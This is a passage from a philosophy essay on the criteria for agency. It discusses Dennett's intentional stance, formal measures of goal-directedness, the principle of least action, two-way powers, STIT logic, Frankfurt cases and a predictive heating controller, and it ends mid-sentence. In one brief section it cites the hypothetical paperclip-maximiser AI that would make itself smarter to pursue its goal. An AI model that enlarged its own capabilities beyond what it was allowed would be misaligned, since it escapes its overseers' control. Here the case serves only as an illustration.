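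More than one pattern can be real in the same data. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones have different accounts of what Ella believes and wants, and both accounts predict her well over the years. They sometimes disagree about what she will do next, and each is sometimes wrong and treats the mistake as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which account gives her actual beliefs. He calls this position "mild realism". It is weaker than Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain, but stronger than the view he attributes to Richard Rorty, that the patterns exist only for the people who see them. Against Rorty, Dennett argues that people can bet successfully on some patterns but not on others, such as those astrologers see.

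*Really Real Patterns* (2022) argues that it is still unclear how much realism this amounts to, and proposes that a physical system really has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. This would rule out interpretations in which the pattern comes from the translation rather than from the system. Without a limit of this kind, an ingenious enough observer could interpret the motions of the air in a room as a game of chess.

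### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018) turn the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. The observer considers two sets of hypotheses about the system. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* hypothesis is that the system has a particular goal. The observer works out which actions would best serve that goal at each step, then assumes that the system takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, the rate of mistakes.

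Averaging over all the device hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, gives a probability *M*<sub>d</sub> for the observed behaviour. Doing the same with the agent hypotheses gives *M*<sub>g</sub>. If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>d</sub> + *M*<sub>g</sub>).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices they considered respond only to what is in the next cell, which can be any of six kinds, and to the triangle's last move, which can be any of four. That makes 24 situations with four possible responses to each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules for a device, even before allowing for mistakes. The agents have just four possible goals, one for each balloon.

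The results below are negative log likelihoods, −ln *M*. A lower number means that the hypotheses made the behaviour more probable.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Heading straight for a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Taking a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

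When the triangle heads straight for a balloon, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. Since e^6.85 is about 944, the odds are about 944 to 1 that it is an agent. On the roundabout route, the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, and it was still classified as an agent, so an agent doesn't have to be good at pursuing its goal.

The other results show less about agency than they seem to. A triangle that follows walls may have a goal involving walls, but the observer considered only goals involving balloons, so the result shows only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon. Neither set of hypotheses explains the 100 random moves. Giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have scored 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than either. But the method allows only two answers, and it gives "device" a probability of 0.92.

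The answer can also depend on what the observer assumes about agents. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The device hypotheses scored 64.49, agents with a fixed goal scored 92.14, and agents that could change goals scored 30.30. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probabilities are subjective and depend on the observer's background knowledge.

They also consider letting a device be any computer program, with shorter programs counted as more probable. One such program combines a planner with a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner to the agent description. They suggest penalising programs for running time as well. But that favours the agent description too much, because the observer does the agent's planning and the time this takes isn't counted, so they propose penalising complicated goals more heavily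 to compensate. This seems reasonable, but the observer has to choose how heavy the penalty should be.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a choice between two categories. A mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. They model mice of every level of competence, each picking a direction with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β = 0 means moving at random. They find the β that best predicts the actual mouse, and the score is how much better this model predicts it than random guessing would. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2 and the score is

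0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse scores 0.69 whether it always goes towards the cheese or always avoids it, because the measure is based on how unlikely the result is to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as pursuing the black hole. This isn't very damaging, because if every move is equally good, the best model of a mouse with that goal is random movement, and the score is 0, as it should be. Their better objection is that goals described in different detail can get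 the same score. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the score is the same if these goals predict the same runs. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the score describes how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett could agree and add that the fit of a given model is still an objective fact, but he would have to leave the choice of model to the observer. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which uses only a system's outward behaviour, likewise allows that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

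### Who compares the options

In the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, the observer weighs the alternatives. For each balloon, the observer works out the value of every move from every cell, then checks whether the triangle made the best moves. The triangle need not work out anything. In the simulator, the experimenter can dictate its moves, which makes it rather like Frankfurt's spider with strings tied to its legs. A recording of the same moves would get the same odds of 944 to 1.

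In *True Believers*, Dennett separates the claim that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour from the claim that a similar pattern in the brain produces it. He thought the evidence had put the first beyond doubt. He expected some version of the second to prove correct, but he didn't think it had to. In *Real Patterns*, he quotes Anscombe's remark that an account of practical reasoning describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions", and need not describe actual mental processes. The shape of a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics, though nothing in the bird represents them. Selection or learning might have shaped behaviour to fit the principles of good choice in the same way.

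So a successful prediction from the intentional stance shows that a system does roughly what a deliberator would do, which is not yet evidence that it deliberates. Such predictions help anyone who wants to count spiders as agents without deciding whether spiders compare options, but they don't help the deliberative account, which is about what happens in the agent.

### A stone that takes the best path

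Orseau and colleagues argue for treating a falling stone as a device because saying that it "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the parabola directly. But a goal drawn from physics would explain the stone's motion better than the goal of reaching the ground.

The *action* of a path is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the duration of the path. Suppose someone throws a 1 kg stone straight up and it lands one second later, with gravity at 10 m/s². Consider the possible paths on which its height at time *t* is *at*(1 − *t*) metres. All of them start and end on the ground at the right times, and a larger *a* means a higher throw. The stone's speed at time *t* is *a*(1 − 2*t*), so the kinetic part of the action is

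∫₀¹ ½*a*²(1 − 2*t*)² d*t* = *a*²/6,

and the potential part is

∫₀¹ 10*at*(1 − *t*) d*t* = 10*a*/6.

The action is therefore (*a*² − 10*a*)/6. It equals −4 at both *a* = 4 and *a* = 6, and reaches its lowest value, about −4.17, at *a* = 5. This is the true path, on which the stone leaves the ground at 5 m/s and rises to 1.25 m.

The true path also has less action than paths of any other shape. If you add a deviation *η*(*t*) that is zero at the start and the end, the action increases by ½∫*η*′(*t*)² d*t*, which can't be negative. So we can correctly describe the stone as following the best of infinitely many alternatives, even though it doesn't compare any of them.

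The word "best" isn't always right, however. What holds in general is that the action is *stationary*, which means that very small changes to the path make no difference to it to first order. The path may be a minimum, but it may also be like the middle of a saddle, from which the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. A marble lying still at the bottom of a frictionless bowl is an example. Suppose it weighs 1 kg and would take one second to roll from one side to the other. If we measure potential energy from the bottom, lying still has an action of 0. Compare this with paths on which the marble makes *n* excursions, to alternate sides, in *T* seconds, reaching a small distance *ε* each time. Their action is

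(π²*ε*²/4)(*n*²/*T* − *T*).

Over half a second, this is positive for every *n*, so lying still has the least action. Over two seconds, one excursion has negative action and four have positive action. The marble lies still in both cases, but over two seconds its path neither minimises nor maximises the action.

People have argued about such descriptions since the seventeenth century. Pierre de Fermat derived the law of refraction by assuming that light takes the quickest path, and in 1662 Claude Clerselier, a follower of Descartes, objected that this was a moral principle and not a physical one, since nature acts without foreknowledge or choice. In the 1740s Pierre Louis Maupertuis, who gave the principle of least action its name, took it as evidence of a wise creator. The usual answer today is closer to Clerselier's. For systems like the stone, requiring the action to be stationary is mathematically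 equivalent to requiring Newton's laws to hold at every moment. The stone need only respond to the force on it now, and the alternative paths are part of the physicist's calculation, not of what happens to the stone.

Dennett can also explain why the stone isn't an intentional system. To find the path of least action, we had to say in advance where the stone would be after one second. With Newton's laws, we can predict when it will land from only the speed at which it left the ground. So when we describe the stone by its goal, we assume part of what we wanted to predict, as with the lectern. The goal description doesn't meet Bennett's condition either, because one law already covers all the cases.

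But the example does weaken the argument that a system is an agent because it is useful to describe it as one. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) responds to the criticism that talk of AI systems as intentional agents is only a useful heuristic. It argues that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency, and perhaps its indispensability to explanation, is at least good evidence that the systems really are intentional agents. The principle of least action is very useful in physics, but it gives us no reason to think that stones choose their paths. Any good argument here has to rest on indispensability, and we don't need to give the stone a goal because we can explain its path with Newton's laws.

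### A rock that fits a pipe

Zachary Kenton and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* that a system can be optimal by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water. If we look only at what the rock actually does, we may mistake it for an agent whose goal is to stop the water.

The objection applies to MacDermott and colleagues' score if we treat the rock's width as its "decision". Suppose there are ten possible widths and only one of them blocks the pipe. The rock has that width, so it gets the maximum score, ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

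It is less clear that Orseau and colleagues have to call a smooth round rock an agent. "It stays where it is" is already a very short description, and mentioning a goal wouldn't shorten it. *Discovering Agents* points out that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, no description can compress them much. The objection is more serious for a jagged rock that fits a jagged hole. Describing every edge of the rock would take a long time, but "it has whatever shape blocks this hole" is short and accurate. The goal compresses the data very well, even though the rock isn't trying to do anything.

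Dennett can reply that he requires a system to be *reliably* predictable. Someone who thought the rock wanted to stop the water would expect it to do so in a wider pipe too, and would be wrong. A plumber with that goal would find a bigger rock. This reply seems right, but it makes goals depend on what a system would do in a different situation, and you may not be able to learn that without changing the situation, for example by widening the pipe.

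## Having more than one option open

Perhaps an agent only needs to have more than one option open to it, whether or not it ever thinks about those options. A plumber who wants to stop the water can pick a bigger rock, whereas the rock in the pipe has no choice about its size. This requirement is weaker than the deliberative account's, since a spider might have several things it could do without comparing them. But it is hard to test, because it depends on possible actions that don't happen.

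### What fire can do and what a doctor can do

The best-known early version of the idea is in Aristotle's *Metaphysics Book 9 (Θ)*. He says that something hot can only heat other things, but the art of medicine can produce either disease or health because it is a kind of knowledge. A doctor who understands health also understands its absence, so the knowledge that lets her cure a patient also lets her make him ill. The *Introduction* (2026) to a journal issue on such powers explains that Plato had already used a similar example, in which only someone who can do a sum is able to lie about the answer.

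When fire meets something that can burn and nothing gets in the way, the fire must burn it. Medical skill can produce either health or illness, so if it worked the same way, a doctor who met a patient would have to make him healthy and ill at the same time, which is impossible. Aristotle concludes that something else must decide between the two effects, and he calls it "desire or will". The doctor's skill alone leaves both effects possible, but Aristotle adds that once she decisively desires one of them and the patient is there to treat, she must bring it about.

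Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, denies that Aristotle believed in a single power to act or not to act. Defenders of such a power often quote his remark that whenever acting is "in our power", so is not acting. Campbell points out that the Greek phrase has no connection with Aristotle's word for a power, and translates it as "up to us". On this reading, Aristotle means only that we cause what we leave undone as well as what we do. For example, a captain who could have steered his ship to safety but didn't is in this sense a cause of the wreck.

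### Two-way powers

Whatever Aristotle thought, several modern philosophers do believe in a power to act or not to act, and they call it a *two-way power*. They owe part of the idea to Anthony Kenny, who in 1975 divided what a person can do into ability and opportunity. An ability is internal to the agent and an opportunity is external. If someone steals your bicycle, you lose the opportunity to cycle but not the ability. (Kenny didn't mean that everything inside your body counts as internal. An illness, like a prison, can stop you from using an ability that you still have.)

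Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, uses this distinction to say what human agency is. A person has a two-way power to do something if she has the ability and the opportunity both to do it and not to do it, and it is up to her which happens. Someone with eggs, a pan and the necessary skill has a two-way power to cook an omelette. Hearing is not a two-way power, because someone whose ears work will hear a bell ring if nothing interferes. She can avoid hearing it only by changing the conditions, for instance by covering her ears.

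By this test, the thermostat has a one-way power, even though it has two outputs. When the room is at 19 °C and the device is working properly, it turns the heating on and cannot leave it off.

The account also covers things people do by accident. Someone who unwittingly starts a war by pressing a button had no two-way power to start a war, because she didn't know how. But she did have a two-way power to press the button, and she started the war by pressing it. When someone refuses to greet a man in order to offend him, that also counts as an action, although it involves no movement, because it was up to her whether to greet him.

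Kim Frost has raised a dilemma for accounts of this kind. Steward (2020) sets it out and tries to answer it in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*. Suppose we distinguish powers by what they are powers to do. If a single description covers both acting and refraining, the power seems to be one-way after all, just as someone who can cry on any day of the week doesn't have a seven-way power. If no single description covers both, we seem to have two one-way powers.

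Alvarez argues that a two-way power can't be two one-way powers, because each would operate whenever its conditions held, and the person would both cook the omelette and not cook it. Helen Steward holds that agents exercise a two-way power only by acting, and that the power is two-way because it is up to the agent whether to exercise it. This seems a reasonable answer to the dilemma, but it depends entirely on what "up to the agent" means. If we could already say when something is up to a system, we wouldn't need the idea of two-way powers to work out which systems are agents.

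### Settling

Steward has tried to explain what having more than one option open involves. She holds that an agent *settles* what her body will do when she acts. Until then, what will happen remains open. Her desires, reasons and intentions may make one movement likely but never inevitable, because she still has to act. Steward thinks this is how we ordinarily understand people, and cites weakness of will as evidence. For example, we are not baffled when a man has excellent reasons to get out of bed and firmly resolves to do it, but stays there.

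Settling doesn't require any deliberation. Steward's examples include pacing aimlessly up and down a room and the fiddling and jiggling that most people do all day. She also applies the idea to animals above a certain level of complexity, and she has an answer for anyone who thinks that instinct leaves them no choice. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to refrain from stalking it. But the cat can still go round a bush by one side or the other, creep faster or slower, and crouch here or there. An action therefore needs only *some* description under which the agent could have not done it. (Davidson made a similar move when he required an action to be intentional only under some description.)

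Steward thinks vacuum cleaners and computers settle nothing. When a computer opens a program, its parts affect one another, and the computer as a whole has no further influence. She argues that an animal as a whole does have an influence. To type a paragraph, she has to keep her balance, hold her fingers over the right keys, remember her English and think of what to say, all at once. It would be an enormous coincidence if these things kept happening together by themselves, so something must organise them, and she thinks the animal does.

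But many things besides animals organise their parts. A computer's operating system makes thousands of processes run in the right order, and we don't have to treat that as a coincidence either. Steward may be right that we can't explain an animal's movements neuron by neuron, but it seems we can't explain a large computer program transistor by transistor either. So her argument doesn't show why the animal settles anything and the computer doesn't.

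### The logic of "sees to it that"

STIT logic, which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in the 1980s, makes the idea of settling more exact. Its name comes from "sees to it that". It represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. A *moment* is a point in the tree, and a *history* is one complete path through it. At each moment, an agent's options divide the histories passing through it into groups. By choosing an option, the agent selects one group, but other agents or chance may determine which history in that group comes about.

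Let *H* be the set of all histories through the present moment, [*P*] the set of those on which *P* is true, and *C*(*h*) the group that the agent selects if the actual history is *h*. Then, in the version that John Horty and Belnap developed, the agent sees to it that *P* on history *h* if and only if

*C*(*h*) ⊆ [*P*] and [*P*] ≠ *H*.

In other words, her choice guarantees *P*, and *P* could have failed.

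Suppose that the commuter is at her front door and only two histories are possible. On *h*₁ she takes the bus and on *h*₂ she walks, so her options are {*h*₁} and {*h*₂}. Let *P* be "she takes the bus". If she takes it, *P* is true on every history in {*h*₁} and false on *h*₂, so she sees to it that she takes the bus. Now let *P* be "the sun rises tomorrow", which is true on both. Her choice still guarantees *P*, but *P* couldn't have failed, so she doesn't see to it that the sun rises. (A simpler version, named after Brian Chellas, leaves out the second condition, and on that version she does.)

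The condition about guarantees matters once we add the weather. Suppose walking is compatible with two histories, one with rain and one without. If she walks and it doesn't rain, she stays dry, but she hasn't seen to it that she stays dry, because her choice left it possible that she would get wet.

We can replace the commuter with a switch that contains a radioactive atom. If the atom decays in the next minute, the switch turns a lamp red, and otherwise it turns the lamp green. Nothing that has happened so far determines which. The tree has two branches, as before, and we can treat {red} and {green} as the switch's options. If the lamp turns red, the switch's "choice" guaranteed that the lamp would be red, and the lamp could have been green. So the switch sees to it that the lamp is red.

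Belnap and his colleagues can exclude the switch only because anyone who uses their logic must first list the agents and their options, and can leave the switch off the list. We therefore can't use the formula to determine which things are agents, though this isn't a defect in a system for reasoning about what agents bring about.

### Biehl's definition of an action

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, starts from a problem that the tree avoids. If the laws of physics, including any chance they involve, determine everything that happens, then the agent seems not to make any of it happen. He looks for agents in simple artificial worlds where the same rules apply everywhere, such as the Game of Life, which Dennett used as an example. Biehl also allows worlds whose rules involve chance. In these worlds an entity is a pattern that extends through space and time, and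 a trajectory is a complete history of the world.

According to the definition of action that Biehl proposed in 2017, an entity acts at a given step only if there is another possible trajectory in which its surroundings at that step are the same but the entity does something different next. Its surroundings alone therefore don't determine what it does next.

This criterion works even in a world without chance, because the two trajectories can differ in what is inside the entity. But a great many things meet it. When our thermostat's room is at 20 °C, the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. The device does different things in the same surroundings, so by this criterion it acts. A lamp that someone left on years ago would seem to qualify too, if we count it as an entity and it might have been off all this time.

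For Biehl, an agent must perceive and pursue goals as well as act in this sense, and he leaves the definition of goals for later. He also needs a separate way to pick out the entities, and he suggests looking for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. A living body meets this condition, but he notes that a soap bubble does too.

### If only one future is possible

Determinism is the thesis that a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If determinism is true, the tree of histories has no branches, so nothing that happens could have failed to happen. It follows, on Horty and Belnap's definition, that nobody ever sees to it that anything happens.

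We don't know whether determinism is true, but we do know that people act. So having more than one possible future can't be part of what it is to act.

Steward accepts that agency and determinism are incompatible. If physicists proved determinism beyond doubt, she would give up her view, but she thinks nothing we now know requires her to. She also denies that determinism is a question for physics alone, because it is a claim about all facts, including facts about revolutions and stock market crashes, and we would need a further argument to show that the laws of physics dictate those. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) goes further, arguing that modern physics doesn't support the view that past conditions determine our choices. He develops a model of decision-making in which more than one action is physically open to a person, who controls which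 one to take.

Control is harder to explain, because the radioactive switch also has more than one future physically open to it. If everything about the commuter up to the moment of choice is compatible with either taking the bus or walking, her taking the bus may seem to be luck. Alvarez replies that an action that nothing necessitates may be a matter of choice rather than chance. That is a fair reply to someone who assumes that chance is the only alternative to necessity, but it doesn't explain how a choice differs from a chance event. To explain that, we need to know more about the commuter than how many futures are open to her.

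Other philosophers have tried to find a sense in which people could do otherwise even if determinism is true. G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that "she could have walked" may mean only that she would have walked if she had chosen to. Determinism doesn't rule this out, because if she had chosen differently, something earlier would also have been different.

This *conditional analysis* faces counterexamples in both directions. J. L. Austin described missing a short putt that he could have holed. It isn't true that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try. Keith Lehrer described someone who can't bring himself to choose a red sweet because it reminds him of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but since he can't choose to, it seems wrong to say that he could take one. Alvarez adds that the analysis turns a two-way power into a one-way power, because it makes what the agent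 does depend on conditions outside her control. The same kind of conditional is true of the thermostat, which would have turned the heating on if the room had been colder.

Christian List has proposed a different answer. Suppose that two arrangements of particles, *A* and *B*, both count as the commuter standing at her door, ready to leave. *A* leads to her taking the bus and *B* to her walking. The physical history has no branches, because her particles are in one arrangement or the other. But if we describe her only as a person standing at her door, with her beliefs and desires, both futures are compatible with that description. List argues that this is the right level of description for asking what she can do, since physics has no concept of a person or a choice.

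A natural objection is that if her particles were in arrangement *A*, she couldn't have walked. List would say that this mixes up the two levels. I think a better objection is that almost any vague description leaves more than one future possible. If we say only that the room is at 20 °C, the thermostat could either heat or not heat, and if we say only that a coin is in the air, it could land either way. List can reply that we don't need this vague description to explain what a thermostat does, whereas we do need to talk about people's beliefs and choices. But then his case depends mainly on the argument that people are agents and thermostats aren't, which has to be made before we consider alternatives.

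It may also be enough that the options *look* open to the person deciding. Even if determinism is true, the commuter doesn't know whether she will take the bus until she decides, so she can sensibly consider both taking it and not taking it. On this view, the options needn't be real, since she can deliberate about taking a bus even during a strike she hasn't heard of. How she can reason about the option she won't take is a further puzzle.

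John Locke described a man who is carried in his sleep into a room with somebody he longs to talk to. He wakes up and gladly stays, not knowing that the door is locked. Alvarez says that he exercises his agency in choosing to stay. He couldn't have left, but he could have chosen to leave, perhaps by getting up and trying the door. That seems right, and it means that the alternatives important to agency may be in what the agent can choose or try to do, even when the outcome would be the same.

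Openness from the deliberator's point of view is the easiest kind to reconcile with determinism. But it depends on what she represents, so it can't be used to explain agency without deliberation. Steward's cat, for example, would have options open to it in this sense only if it had a view of them.

### The standby intervener

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt argued, without relying on determinism, against the principle that a person is morally responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise.

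Suppose that Black wants Jones to shoot Smith but would prefer not to get involved. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide against the shooting, Black will make sure that he decides to shoot and carries it out. But Jones decides to shoot Smith for his own reasons, and does so without Black intervening. In many later versions, Black's means of intervening is a device in Jones's brain.

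Jones couldn't have avoided shooting Smith, because Black would otherwise have made him do it. But Jones seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had stayed at home, since Black had no influence on what he did. If so, responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise.

One difficulty is how Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that something has already determined it, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones might still decide not to shoot after Black has chosen not to intervene.

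Even if the example works, it concerns responsibility, and someone may be an agent without being responsible for anything, as a cat presumably is. To apply it to agency, we need to ask whether Jones could have avoided *acting*. Steward says he could. You can shoot someone without performing an action, for instance by dropping a gun that goes off. If Black had stepped in, Jones would have shot Smith, but Black would have settled that the shooting happened, and it wouldn't have been Jones's action. Alvarez likewise denies that manipulating someone's brain so that his finger moves causes him to move his finger. On this view, Jones under Black's control would be like the spider with strings tied to its legs.

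The reply is convincing if Black would have moved Jones's finger directly. It is less convincing if he would have given Jones an overwhelming desire to shoot Smith and not interfered further. The standard theory implies that Jones would then have acted, since his own desire and belief would have caused the movement. Steward rejects that theory, so her position is consistent. But a drug dealer can give someone an overwhelming desire for another dose, and most of us would still say the addict injects himself.

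John Martin Fischer and Derk Pereboom have objected that such a slight alternative couldn't explain why Jones is to blame. Steward agrees that the possibility of becoming a puppet instead wouldn't excuse him. She thinks alternatives matter because there would be no agents without them, not because they make blame fair. Frankfurt's example can therefore refute the principle he was attacking without undermining her claim about agency.

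Some cases seem to remove the alternatives without any intervener. If a mother's children are in a burning house and nobody else can save them, she may be unable to refrain from running in. Steward accepts this but says that she still has options, such as which door to use and whether to call out as she goes. Alvarez thinks that the mother can refrain but lacks a motive to. If someone told her that running in would make the children more likely to die, she would stay outside, however strongly she felt the pull.

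Alvarez's answer seems better to me, because the choice between two doors has little to do with why the rescue is something the mother does. But Alvarez's evidence for the ability is that the mother would act differently if she expected different consequences. Alvarez doesn't define the ability this way, since she rejects conditional analyses. Still, a determinist can accept everything Alvarez says about what the mother would do, and it is hard to see what further fact would show that the rescue is up to the mother.

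### Whether real alternatives are necessary

Philosophers have also imagined cases with no standby intervener. Suppose something has blocked every pathway in Jones's brain except those he uses when he decides to shoot Smith. He can't even begin to decide otherwise. But his thoughts never reach the blocked pathways, so everything happens just as it would have without the blocks.

If an action requires a real alternative, then Jones doesn't act in this case, although he would have acted if the unused pathways had been clear. That is hard to believe, since the blocks make no difference to how he comes to pull the trigger. Steward could reply that they do make a difference, because they leave him nothing to settle. Someone who already shares her view of action may find this reply natural, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt that view.

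So it is doubtful that an agent needs more than one physically possible future. A weaker and more plausible requirement is that an agent has abilities it isn't using at the moment. The cook who leaves the eggs in the fridge can still make an omelette, and Jones still knows how to put a gun down, even if the blocks stop him from doing it now. But having unused abilities doesn't distinguish agents from everything else either, because a thermostat with the heating off can still turn it on.

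Giving the thermostat real alternatives wouldn't make it an agent. We could connect it to the radioactive atom, so that the heating went on or off at random between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C. It would then have several possible futures every hour, but whether the atom decays doesn't depend on whether the room needs heating. The commuter, by contrast, takes the bus because of what she expects from the bus and from walking, and that may be true even if only one future was ever possible.

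## Predicting and comparing what each option would bring

If the commuter takes the bus because of what she expects from it, she must be able to predict what taking the bus and walking would each lead to, and to compare the two. Defenders of the deliberative account think that stones and thermostats lack this ability.

### Choosing by forecast

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of thinking "consequentialist cognition". He writes on Arbital that a system thinks this way if it does X because it predicts X will lead to an outcome it prefers.

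His example is a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. People often predict that such a machine would make itself smarter if it could. They assume that it can forecast what would happen with and without the improvement, that it forecasts more paperclips with it, that it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, and that it does whatever it expects to lead to more. If any of these assumptions is false, the prediction fails. For example, a machine that wanted paperclips but couldn't foresee the effects of being smarter would have no reason to improve itself.

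A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may have no model of what would happen if it moved the paddle up, and may just repeat moves that won before. You can still explain its moves by saying that they win, but Yudkowsky calls such a system "pseudoconsequentialist" because it doesn't forecast their results. He says the same about natural selection.

Forecasting doesn't always involve comparing. A planner can start from the desired outcome and work backwards, looking at each stage for a step that would lead to the next. Someone who wants to be in Oxford tomorrow might work back to a flight, then to a taxi to the airport, and set off. She takes the taxi because of what it will lead to, but if she stopped at the first plan that worked, she never compared it with another. So a system could choose by forecast without weighing alternatives, as the deliberative account requires.

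Adlam and colleagues do require the comparison. Their general formula for the expected utility of action *i* is

*E*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>ij</sub> *U*<sub>ij</sub>,

where *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that the action leads to outcome *j*, and *U*<sub>ij</sub> is the utility of that outcome when it follows from that action. The figure of −3 for walking to campus came from this formula. The agent needn't pick the option with the highest *E* every time, because the condition is only that it *can* do so reliably.

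Adlam and colleagues chose a demanding concept of agency on purpose. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their well-known AI textbook, count even a thermostat as a "simple reflex agent". A robot vacuum cleaner that stores where it has been is more sophisticated, since it has a model of the room, but it doesn't use the model to compare options. A robot taxi compares options when it scores several routes for time, cost and comfort. Adlam and colleagues think that only the taxi resembles a person deliberating, and that people call thermostats agents only in a broad and metaphorical sense.

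In support, they cite experiments in which people felt more in control when they could choose between actions with different outcomes. But this is evidence about the feeling of agency. If two buttons ring the same bell, you may feel less in control when you press one, but pressing it is still something you do.

### A thermostat that compares

The forecasting thermostat described earlier only chose between heating and not heating, and a plain switch could match its choices. Suppose a cold room has a more elaborate version, a predictive controller, which can set the heating to off, half power or full power. For each setting, it forecasts the temperature an hour from now and calculates a penalty, which is the square of the forecast temperature's distance from 20 °C plus an amount for energy use.

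| Heating | Forecast | Squared distance from 20 | Energy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 17 °C | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Half | 19 °C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Full | 20.5 °C | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |

The controller picks half power. In the formula, each setting has a single outcome with probability 1, and its utility is minus the cost.

A plain thermostat in the same room would turn the heating on because its reading was below 19.5 °C, regardless of the price of energy. If the price halves, the controller's totals become 9, 1.5 and 1.25, and it switches to full power.

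The controller can also take account of things it isn't sure about. Suppose an open window would make the room 1.5 °C colder at every setting. The costs would then be 20.25, 7.25 and 3. If the controller puts the chance of an open window at 10%, the expected cost of half power is

(0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 7.25) = 2.525,

and the expected cost of full power is

(0.9 × 2.25) + (0.1 × 3) = 2.325.

So it picks full power, even though the window is probably shut and half power would be better if it were.

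This device has several settings available, compares them by their predicted results, and would select a different one if those results were different, so it satisfies all three claims that make up the idea of weighing alternatives. But it is a heating control, and few people would say that it *does* things in the sense that a person crossing a road does.

Adlam and colleagues require an agent to be able to *create* a world model, so a defender of the account could object that an engineer may have typed this one in. But it isn't hard to build a controller that makes its own model by estimating the room's heat loss from a week of temperature readings.

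She could also add a condition from *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025), which divides systems into three classes. Some turn inputs directly into outputs, some also have a memory but follow fixed rules, and some have rules that change as a result of the system's own activity. Kagan and colleagues argue that only systems in the third class can be agents, though not all of them need be. They also say a thermostat isn't an agent, because it can't evaluate alternative possibilities and "merely reacts".

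That description doesn't fit the predictive controller, which evaluates three possibilities every hour. With a fixed model, it would still not reach the third class. But if it revised its estimate of the heat loss every night, its rule for turning readings into settings would change with its own history, and it would qualify. It is hard to believe that updating one number turns a device into an agent. The condition also seems unnecessary for agency, since a person who learned nothing for an afternoon could still act, for example by making lunch.

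The narrowness of the controller's forecasts doesn't seem to rule it out as an agent. It can't follow the effects of heating beyond the temperature and the energy bill, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a critical part of human intelligence is the ability to follow consequences from one domain into another. For example, a chess move can win a game that wins a tournament, and the prize money can rent a car to drive to the supermarket for milk. But a chess program's forecasts are also limited to the board, and Yudkowsky still counts it as choosing by consequences. Breadth may explain why people are so much more *capable* than the controller, but it comes in degrees, and acting doesn't seem to begin at any particular one.

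The defender could instead accept that the controller is a very limited agent. It is less clear that the controller isn't an agent than that a thrown stone isn't, so the case can't refute her outright. But the controller and a plain thermostat might heat the same room in the same way for months, and she would have to hold that only the controller was acting. Anyone who finds this incredible should conclude that weighing alternatives isn't sufficient for agency. Adlam and colleagues can avoid the problem because they offer their conditions only as necessary.

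### Comparing takes copies

They use those conditions to argue that a purely quantum system can't be an agent. The argument depends on an agent needing a separate copy of its world model for each option. The predictive controller makes such copies easily. It starts three forecasts from the same temperature reading, which is still available after the first forecast.

Quantum information is different. The simplest quantum system, a *qubit*, can be in a state called |0⟩, in a state called |1⟩, or in a *superposition* α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² and |β|² are the chances of finding 0 or 1 when someone measures it. Suppose a machine can copy both of the basic states, so that |0⟩ becomes |00⟩ and |1⟩ becomes |11⟩. Quantum systems evolve *linearly* when nobody measures them, which means that the machine must turn a superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩ into the same superposition of the two results:

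α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

But two real copies of the original qubit would be in the state

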